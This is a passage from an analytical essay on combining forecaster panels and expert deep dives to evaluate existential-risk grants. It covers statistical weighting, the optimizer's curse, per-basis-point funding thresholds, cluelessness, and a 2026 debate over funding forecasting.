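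The average of the 19 forecasts scored −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, which is roughly the score for giving a 70% probability to something that turns out to be true. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. A second group, recruited from a site that pays people for small online tasks, did no better than Van Nostrand, though they had less time and a simpler payment scheme.

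So people with some forecasting experience could predict a careful researcher's conclusions, but the 19 forecasters' time cost 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a companion article, estimates that they provided about 72% as much information per dollar as Van Nostrand. The forecasters therefore supplied about 86% as much information (0.72 × 1.2) at 120% of the cost, before counting the organisers' time.

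A smaller group might have been worth the money, because most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question. If cost is proportional to the number of forecasters, two of the nineteen would cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand and still supply over half of the group's information. But the first two people to answer may have been the keenest, so another pair might do worse.

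The result probably makes the forecasters look more accurate than they are. While doing the research, Van Nostrand read their sources and models, with their predictions and opinions removed. If she relied on the same source as the forecasters, her verdict would tend to match theirs even if the source was wrong. The test also used eight claims about economic history, each of which a good researcher can check in 45 minutes. A grant's effect on extinction is much harder to judge.

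#### How much the forecasts add

The organisers compared forecasts with verdicts one question at a time. A funder with 200 grants also has a statistical way to combine them:

estimated average value = average of the 20 verdicts + b × (average forecast for all 200 − average forecast for the 20).

Here b is the slope of the line that best predicts verdicts from forecasts. Suppose the evaluator's 20 verdicts average 0.4 basis points of risk removed, the forecasts average 0.6 for those 20 grants and 0.5 for all 200, and b is 0.8. The 20 grants drawn seem slightly better than average, so the estimate for all 200 falls to 0.4 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.32 basis points.

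Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formulas for planning such a study. They had medical data in mind, with a few expensive labels from doctors and many cheap ones from a computer, but the mathematics is the same. If n is the number of deep dives and ρ is the correlation between forecasts and verdicts, the estimated average is as precise as one from

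n / (1 − ρ² × share of grants without a deep dive)

deep dives alone. With 20 deep dives, 200 grants and a correlation of 0.6, this is 20 / (1 − 0.36 × 0.9), or about 30. The forecasts are worth ten extra deep dives. If a deep dive costs $20,000, it makes sense to spend up to about $1,000 per grant on forecasts.

The gain depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.4, the forecasts make the 20 deep dives as informative as 23, and at 0.8, as informative as 47. Weak forecasts can make the estimate worse, because the funder has to estimate b from the same 20 grants and may get it wrong. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that with normally distributed values and a very large pool, forecasts improve the estimate only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 deep dives. A funder can't easily tell whether the correlation is that high, because an observed correlation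 of 0.6 in 20 grants is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Several rounds with the same forecasters would narrow this range.

The formula applies to the average grant, but a funder mostly wants to know which grants to make. For a single grant, a correlation of 0.6 between the quick forecast and the deep dive's verdict reduces the typical error in predicting that verdict by only 20%, since √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. Quick forecasts can therefore help the funder choose which applications to examine more closely, but they can't replace a deep dive on a large grant.

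The companion article also warns that forecasters who always predict a venture capitalist will turn a company down may be right 99 times out of 100 and still miss the one company that makes nearly all the money. Grants may follow a similar pattern, since the researchers who valued the 2018 grants often attributed most of the total value to a single grant. If one grant out of 200 is worth more than all the others combined, a random sample of 20 has a 90% chance of missing it.

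A better design gives a deep dive to each of the ten grants with the highest forecasts, then draws another ten from the remaining 190. The total value is then

(sum of the first ten verdicts) + 190 × (average of the other ten).

The random half shows how often forecasters overlook something good. But forecasters who know that a high estimate leads to a deep dive might change their answers to influence which ones they are paid on. The funder should therefore pick the top ten using other people's estimates.

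Paying forecasters for beating the group's average, as the experiment did, also discourages them from sharing what they find. Some wrote detailed comments anyway, but they didn't work together. A funder could pay separately for useful evidence. To measure how useful a comment is, the funder could, for example, show it to half the forecasters and check whether they become more accurate than the rest.

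### Weighting two finished estimates

Sometimes the funder has a panel forecast and a separate deep dive on the same grant, and must combine them. Suppose the panel estimates that a $50 million programme would remove 2 basis points of risk, and the estimate from the deep dive is 20 basis points. The programme would then cost $25 million per basis point on the panel's estimate and $2.5 million on the deep dive's.

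The usual solution gives each source a weight that reflects its precision. Because the estimates differ by a large factor, it is better to do this with logarithms. Say the panel's error has a standard deviation of 1.0 in powers of ten, so the truth is probably within a factor of ten of its estimate. The deep dive's standard deviation is 0.7, which means a factor of five. If the errors are independent, each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. The panel gets 33% and the deep dive 67%, and

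log₁₀(combined estimate) = 0.33 × log₁₀(2) + 0.67 × log₁₀(20) = 0.97,

which makes the combined estimate about 9 basis points.

If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the panel's weight becomes

(d² − ρpd) / (p² + d² − 2ρpd),

where p and d are the standard deviations for the panel and the deep dive. With ρ = 0.5, the panel's weight falls to 18%.

| Estimate | Basis points | Standard deviation (powers of ten) | 90% range |
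|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 2 | 1.0 | 0.05 to 88 |
| Deep dive alone | 20 | 0.7 | 1.4 to 280 |
| Combined, independent errors | 9 | 0.57 | 1.1 to 82 |
| Combined, correlation of 0.5 | 13 | 0.68 | 1.0 to 180 |

If the errors are correlated, the combined estimate is hardly more certain than the deep dive alone. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that this correlation can greatly reduce the value of consulting more sources.

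The correlation is again only a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. At a correlation of 0.7, the panel would get no weight, and above that its weight would be negative. At 0.9, the formula combines a panel forecast of 2 and a deep-dive estimate of 20 into 81. This can make sense mathematically, because if the two sources usually err in the same direction, a low panel forecast suggests that the deep dive is also too low. But no funder should act on this result without excellent evidence of the correlation.

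*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, supports this caution. Researchers have known how to calculate the best weights in theory since 1969, but in practice they estimate correlations so poorly that ignoring the correlations has usually worked better, and simple averages have been hard to beat. Giving the panel and the deep dive equal weight would produce an estimate of about 6 basis points, so the reasonable choices run from 6 to 13. That range is small compared with the uncertainty in either source, so a funder shouldn't spend long choosing the weights.

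It is more useful to find out how reliable the sources are. The ranges people give for their own estimates tend to be too narrow, as the 2018 grants experiment suggested. A funder could instead pay two teams to study the same ten grants without talking to each other. If their estimates typically differ by a factor of ten (a standard deviation of 1.0 orders of magnitude for the difference), each team's own standard deviation is about 1.0/√2, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. This is a minimum, because the comparison can't detect errors that both teams make.

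The combined estimate of 13 basis points is also a median. The value equation requires the mean, which is about 46 because there is a small chance of a very large effect. But no programme can remove more than the baseline risk of 2%, or 200 basis points, and ruling out larger effects lowers the mean to about 27. A funder who uses means should always apply this limit. Otherwise, an intervention can look better only because its estimate is less precise.

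### Double counting and advocates

The calculation double-counts the deep dive if the panel has already read it. Suppose the panel first estimates 2 basis points, reads the deep dive's estimate of 20, and moves halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale, to 6.3. The funder then combines the 6.3 with the 20 using the weights for independent errors and gets about 14. The deep dive now has 84% of the total weight instead of 67%, because it also influenced the panel's estimate. The funder should either combine the deep dive with the panel's first estimate or use the panel's second estimate as the final answer.

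The overlap can be harder to spot. Righetti's results resemble those of the institute's panel on AI and epidemics. In both, AI multiplies the annual risk by five to seven, though they assume different AI abilities and the panel counted more kinds of epidemic. But Righetti also helped write the panel study and used data from a forecasting survey in the deep dive, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

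Precision weights also assume that both sources are unbiased, but a deep dive written by the applicant is almost certainly biased. If applicants' past estimates were typically three times as high as those of independent evaluators, the funder could divide the 20 by three before combining it with the panel's 2. With the same weights, the combined estimate would fall from 9 to about 4.5. But few funders have the records to calculate this correction, and applicants who learn of it may inflate their numbers further. Applicants also choose what to publish, so the funder may never see the analyses that made their projects look bad.

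When a grant applicant writes the deep dive, the funder is safer ignoring its final number and using the rest. The applicant knows the project's plans, staff and other funding best, and the funder can check most of that information. The panel can then put its own numbers on each step of the applicant's reasoning. For a large grant, the funder should also pay someone to write the case against it.

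### When a deep dive should override the panel

Averaging makes little sense if the expert has found a fact that would greatly change the panel's forecast. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 10% chance that the grant will lead to the alignment team's method being adopted. The expert then learns that a leading developer has signed an agreement to use the method if the team finishes it, and that the team can't finish without the money. The chance might now be 60%. The funder can tell the panel this fact, without the expert's estimate, and see whether the forecasts change. If the panel has no good reason to doubt the fact, the funder should use the panel's new forecast instead of averaging it with the old one.

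The funder should replace only the adoption estimate, because knowing about the agreement doesn't make the author a better judge of the baseline risk or of how much of it the method would remove. If the baseline risk is 2% and the method would remove 5% of it, the new adoption figure raises the grant's effect from 1 basis point to 6, regardless of the author's views on the other two figures.

The situation is different if the author simply finds an argument more convincing than the panel does. Carlsmith's views changed little after he read the superforecasters' reviews, partly because he didn't find their written arguments persuasive and partly because they have a thin record on such long-term questions. That is reasonable for an author who has thought about the subject for years. But he also suggests that good forecasters' biggest advantage may be in weighing arguments, which is hard to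 explain in writing. A panel with a good record may therefore be right even if it gives poor reasons, so a funder who can't judge the argument should give both sides some weight.

The size of the disagreement can also indicate a problem with the forecasts. If the errors are independent, the difference between the panel and the deep dive in the example has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.7²), or about 1.2 powers of ten, so a tenfold gap is not unusual. A gap of several thousandfold would be about three standard deviations, and would more likely come from a mistake in the units, a misread question or a missing fact than from chance. The funder should look for the cause before averaging the forecasts.

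### What cheap AI forecasts change

Human forecasters cost too much in the Foretold experiment, but AI systems have since become far cheaper. In 2026, for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. At that price, five questions about each of 200 grants would cost $8,000, less than half the $20,000 assumed for one deep dive.

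The system's answer was 7%. Another company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will know which was best until 2040. The two AI systems may well be built on similar models and use many of the same websites, so their similar answers don't count as independent forecasts.

Deep dives are still needed when forecasts are cheap. If forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the evaluator's verdicts, even forecasting an unlimited number of grants would make 20 deep dives only as informative as about 31 without forecasts. Running the same system a thousand times won't raise the correlation much if it keeps making the same mistake. Once forecasts cost almost nothing, the funder should spend the savings on evaluators, or on finding forecasters who predict the evaluators' verdicts better. Twenty verdicts a year would also show how well the AI systems predict a careful expert's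 judgments.

AI could also reduce the work that deep dives require. It can draft a pathway model for every applicant, look for missing paths and redo the arithmetic, which would probably have caught the errors in the GovAI model. But if every estimate comes from an AI trained to match one evaluator, the funder will reproduce that evaluator's blind spots across all 200 grants, and applicants may learn to tailor their applications to the AI. The funder can guard against this by occasionally bringing in an evaluator from a different community whose verdicts the AI wasn't trained on.

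### A procedure for a funder

A funder with 200 applications and enough money for 20 deep dives could proceed as follows:

1. Write a short pathway model for each application, with precise definitions and no numbers. AI can draft these, but a person should check them.
2. Ask an AI forecaster and two or three people with good records to estimate every step and the overall effect. They should do this before seeing any deep dive, and each should reconcile their product with their direct estimate.
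3. Use the AI's estimates to choose ten applications for certain deep dives. Draw another ten by lot from the rest.
4. Give the 20 to evaluators who have no stake in the applicants. They should record a verdict before looking at the forecasts.
5. Have somebody else recalculate every model from its stated inputs.
6. Pay the human forecasters for their accuracy on the ten drawn by lot, and use those ten to correct the forecasts for the applications that nobody studied.
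7. For the largest grants, replace any step where the evaluator found a decisive fact. If the panel and the evaluator still disagree, average them on a logarithmic scale with about two thirds of the weight on the evaluator, then check whether the decision changes at 50% or 80%.
8. Have a second team repeat two or three deep dives each year, without seeing the first team's work, and use the differences to revise the weights.

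The ten random deep dives in the first round will provide little evidence of how well the forecasts predict the verdicts. With only ten, even the theoretical minimum for a useful correlation rises to 0.35. Until a few rounds have passed, the funder should use the corrected forecasts mainly to decide what to study next.

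## Do such estimates improve funding decisions?

A funder turns an estimate into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, the most it will pay to remove one basis point of risk. In the running example, the alignment team's grant costs $10 million per basis point, so a funder should make the grant if its threshold is $20 million but not if it is $5 million.

### What a basis point is worth

In 2021 the researcher Linch Zhang asked other effective altruists what they would pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), and suggested $100 million to $1 billion. NunoSempere describes this range as a gut feeling about the pool of grants. Zhang would pay $100 million if the estimate was resilient, meaning that further research was unlikely to change it much. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned towards funding only research and small early grants. Zhang arrived at the range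 partly by working backwards from one unnamed project that people had recently come to think worth funding, and expected a lot more money to arrive. In September 2022 Zhang worried that others would rely too heavily on these figures. Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and effective altruism lost one of its largest donors.

NunoSempere calculates the lower threshold of $5.4 million by dividing the $3 billion to $15 billion that funders might spend by a total risk of 7% to 30%, so someone who thinks the total risk is smaller should use a higher threshold. The table assumes a budget of $9 billion and treats AI as the only risk.

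| Baseline risk | Threshold per basis point | Price of the alignment grant per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.5 million | $1 million |
| 2% | $45 million | $10 million |
| 0.12% | $750 million | $167 million |

The grant passes in every row because it removes 0.5% of the risk for 0.11% of the budget, whatever the baseline risk. So a funder who keeps the threshold at $5.4 million while lowering the baseline is too strict, and the 160-fold gap between concerned and sceptical forecasters matters less than it seems. But this reasoning applies only to money already committed to reducing existential risk. A donor who could also spend the money on bednets needs a threshold that stays fixed as the risk falls, because otherwise they would pay enormous sums to remove a tiny danger.

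NunoSempere also proposes a ceiling of about $3 billion per basis point of risk, based on an imagined project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. Anything more expensive is probably hopeless, which would rule out the biosecurity campaign estimated at $5.9 billion per basis point using made-up but plausible inputs. Thresholds based on the value of the whole future rule out little. *Thresholds 1* gives a lower bound of £4 billion for a basis point of risk per century, and an upper bound of £2.5 × 10⁵⁵ if the present century is uniquely dangerous.

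### A government's threshold

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. Jones (2025) starts *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* from the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Avoiding a 0.01% risk is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the whole United States, not counting anyone not yet born.

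Jones then models how much to spend. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or very hard to reduce.

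These recommendations seem inconsistent with the assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model seems to compare one year's spending with the benefit of ten. When I correct for this, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best choice in the baseline case would be to spend nothing.

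Jones's value for a basis point doesn't depend on that step and is more useful to a funder. The model is also extremely pessimistic about how much risk money can remove. It assumes that spending a year's US GDP, about $29 trillion, removes 25 basis points. That is more than $1 trillion per basis point, whereas the estimates for charities range from millions to billions. Even if removing a basis point cost a government $10 billion, the standard its agencies already apply to other safety policies would justify the spending.

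### The best-looking grant will probably disappoint

Suppose the funder estimates the value of 200 applications and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are too low as often as they are too high, the highest one is probably too high, because an application is more likely to rank first if its value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

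The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, since the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the funder would have expected before studying the project:

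corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior expectation,

w = (true spread)² / [(true spread)² + (error)²].

As before, we use logarithms. Suppose the true values of grants have a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten, and the panel's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0. Then w = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. A grant that looks ten times as valuable as a typical one is one power of ten ahead, so the funder should expect it to be 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as valuable. The table shows the same calculation for the deep dive and for the two combined, using the errors assumed earlier.

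| Source of the estimate | Error (powers of ten) | Weight on the estimate | A grant that looks 10 times better is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.6 times better |
| Deep dive | 0.7 | 0.34 | 2.2 times better |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.7 times better |

This correction can reverse a decision. If a typical application costs $20 million per basis point, one that appears to cost $2 million is well under a threshold of $5.4 million. After the correction, its cost is about $12.6 million using the panel's estimate and $7.3 million using the combined one, both above the threshold. It would pass only if the error were below about 0.44 orders of magnitude, and few estimates in this field are that accurate.

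The correction doesn't change the ranking if every estimate is equally uncertain and the funder had the same prior expectation for each project. It matters more when some projects are more speculative than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 15 well-studied and 15 speculative interventions. Both kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative ones. A funder who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative intervention 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. Always picking the well-studied intervention with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives. With the correction, the funder chose a well-studied intervention 90% of the time and did better than with either of the other approaches.

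A real funder doesn't know the true spread or the size of the errors. Repeated deep dives give a rough idea of the error, which the funder can use to calculate the true spread from the spread of the estimates. If the estimates vary by 1.12 powers of ten and the error is 1.0, the true spread is √(1.12² − 1.0²), or about 0.5. This figure is probably too high, because mistakes that both teams make about the same grant will look like real differences. A funder could also correct for the curse twice. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, makes no explicit adjustment for it, but titotal notes that GiveWell already multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because of doubts about the main study.

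### Does pooling bury the best projects?

Shrinking every estimate towards the typical grant looks wrong to people who think a few projects do most of the good. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving* that a philanthropist should be willing to back work that is more than 90% likely to fail if success would be valuable enough. Few people recognise such projects in advance, so a funder who waits for agreement will miss them.

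Suppose nine panel members think a strange project would remove 0.1 basis points, and the tenth, who knows the subject best, says 50. The median is 0.1 and the geometric mean is 0.19, so both rank it well below a dull project that everybody puts at 1 basis point. The complaint is fair against those two rules. The arithmetic mean is 5.1, which puts the strange project first, but as in the lottery example, it would do so even if the tenth person were a crank.

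Funding the applications with the most enthusiastic supporters does not solve the problem, because the highest estimates tend to be overestimates (the optimiser's curse). If ten panel members each assess 200 applications, they produce 2,000 estimates. If all the grants were equally good and the errors were independent with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the highest estimate would typically be more than 2,000 times too high.

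It is better to keep the individual answers and treat disagreement as a reason to investigate. Say there is a 10% chance that the tenth person is right about the strange project, and otherwise it removes 0.1 basis points. Funding it blindly removes 5.1 basis points on average. If a deep dive could settle the matter first, the funder would back the strange project when it was good and the dull one when it wasn't, for an average of

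10% × 50 + 90% × 1 = 5.9 basis points.

The extra 0.8 is worth over $4 million at NunoSempere's lower threshold, while the deep dive costs perhaps $20,000. Real deep dives are less reliable than the one assumed here, but the gap between value and cost is very large. A deep dive adds less when panel members agree, though members who defer to one another can agree and still be wrong.

How far to shrink the estimates also depends on whether hits exist. If the spread of grants' true values were 1.5 powers of ten instead of 0.5, a grant that looked ten times better on the panel's estimate would probably be about five times better. People who believe in hits should therefore trust high estimates more, but they need evidence for the wide spread other than the high estimates.

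### What if nobody knows whether a grant helps?

Every calculation so far assumes that the panel has some grounds for judging whether a grant does more good than harm. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves asked when we have such grounds. Helping someone across a road slightly alters the traffic, which changes which children people conceive and everything those children go on to do. These effects may be far larger than the benefit to the person helped, but we have no more reason to expect bad ones than good ones, so Greaves thinks we can ignore them. Cases are harder when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Bednets, for instance, affect population size, which could make the future better or worse in several ways.

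It is often unclear whether an AI grant will reduce risk or add to it, since even alignment research may speed up AI development. Suppose half the panel thinks a project removes 2 basis points of risk and the other half thinks it adds 1. With equal weights, the average is a reduction of 0.5. If the pessimists deserve two thirds of the weight, the average is zero, and if they deserve more, the project adds risk on average. A funder who can't say whether the pessimists deserve 50% or 75% of the weight doesn't know whether the project would help or harm, and averaging the forecasts gives no reason to prefer one weight over the other.

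Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that if we should prefer one option to another only when it does better on every reasonable set of probabilities, an altruist who counts long-run effects can't say that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better choice than a charity that grants wishes to sick children. Anthony DiGiovanni has argued that we haven't thought of many possible consequences, so we can't sensibly give them any weight.

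One answer is that extinction is unusually permanent. The effects of most actions may fade or become impossible to trace, but if humanity survives a danger that would otherwise have wiped it out, that difference lasts. This supports the claim that lowering extinction risk has lasting effects, but it doesn't show that a particular grant lowers the risk, which is what the panel members in the example disagree about.

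Another answer is that the funder has to do something with the money, and a rough guess is better than none. Critics can accept that the funder must choose and still deny that the guess gives it a reason to prefer one option over another. I find this the hardest part of the objection to answer.

The reply is stronger when panel members hold different evidence. A panel can bring together what its members already know, such as whether earlier safety research sped up commercial products, though averaging can't create new evidence.

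A funder can also look for grants whose estimated effect is less likely to switch from benefit to harm when the forecasters are weighted differently. If the optimists think a project removes 2 basis points of risk and the pessimists think it adds only 0.05, the pessimists would need nearly 98% of the weight for the average to show net harm. NunoSempere suggests interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, as a kind of research with little potential for harm. This approach may pass over projects with larger benefits, but the panel's average is not a good reason to fund those projects.

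### The 2026 dispute over funding forecasting

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus Abramovitch (2026) estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years on forecasting. He could find hardly any case where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, whereas work on other causes had freed hens from cages and saved children from malaria. He argued that hits-based giving doesn't justify continued funding, because it also requires dropping bets that fail. In his view, forecasting still gets funded because effective altruists enjoy it as a game.

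Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made a five-figure sum on another prediction market. He said he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. Josh Rosenberg, who replied at length, declared his own interest as head and co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, which depends on such grants.

Rosenberg's clearest example is a request for proposals for better AI benchmarks from Coefficient Giving. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and the results suggested that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle the disagreement about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving told the institute that this had helped inspire the request, and cited the tournament in its public explanation. The old benchmarks did soon become too easy, if anything earlier than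 the forecasters expected. The forecasts therefore influenced a decision and later events supported the reasoning, but nobody has shown that the new benchmarks reduced any risk.

Rosenberg said the institute had also influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most details were confidential. He conceded serious flaws: forecasters had often underestimated AI progress, conditional forecasts were still hard to fit to decision makers' needs, and the impact so far was far from what he had hoped.

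Confidential evidence can persuade the funders who see it, but it can't settle a public argument. Forecasts can also influence policies without improving them. One critic thought that the companies' policies were poor or that the companies ignored them, and that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the policies worse. Abramovitch replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. That is a reason to want outside evaluation, but it doesn't show that Rosenberg's examples are wrong.

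Several commenters on Abramovitch's post took intermediate positions. A representative of the Swift Centre, a forecasting company, denied that it had received millions in grants and said that most of its income came from organisations that wanted help with decisions. Clients' willingness to pay is some evidence that this help is useful, though they may also pay for reassurance. An employee of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, agreed that people had been more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified, but thought it too early to call the work a failure. While investigating a grant for forecasting at a security think tank, the employee found that almost everyone interviewed cared less about the final probabilities than about the process, which made them write clear questions and state their disagreements.

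If that is right, a funder could get much of the benefit from the first steps of an elicitation, before anyone pools the forecasts. It would also explain why more precise forecasts don't seem to lead to better decisions. The Founders Pledge employee knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one.

Coefficient Giving has closed its Forecasting Fund, which commenters said granted $15.9 million in 2025. However, it says its grantmakers often predict the outcomes of their grants to test their judgement. Forecasting projects can still apply to its other funds, where they will presumably have to compete with direct work on AI safety. A forecasting budget of $15.9 million would pay for itself if it made $318 million of other grants 5% more valuable.

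### Testing decisions directly

No published study seems to compare grants made with and without forecasts. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of research results, said in the dispute that she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision making. Researchers in her field already use predicted effects to help decide how many people an experiment needs.

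A trial with a funder would be harder. Suppose grantmakers saw pooled forecasts for half the applications, funded 50 grants from each half, and had independent evaluators judge all 100 afterwards. If the grants' true values varied by 0.5 powers of ten and the evaluators' errors by 0.7, the trial could reliably detect a difference only if forecasts made the typical grant about three times as valuable. It would almost certainly miss a 5% improvement, even though that could justify the cost. The lack of demonstrable gains is therefore weaker evidence against forecasting than Abramovitch suggests, though it doesn't support large claims for forecasting either.

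A cheaper test would cover only the decisions that forecasts change. Grantmakers would record whether they would fund each application, then see the forecast and decide again. If they changed their minds about 20 of 200 applications, the funder could decide those 20 by lottery and have evaluators who knew neither decision compare the projects a few years later. If grantmakers almost never changed their minds, the funder would learn within one grant round that it was paying for forecasts that had little effect on its decisions.
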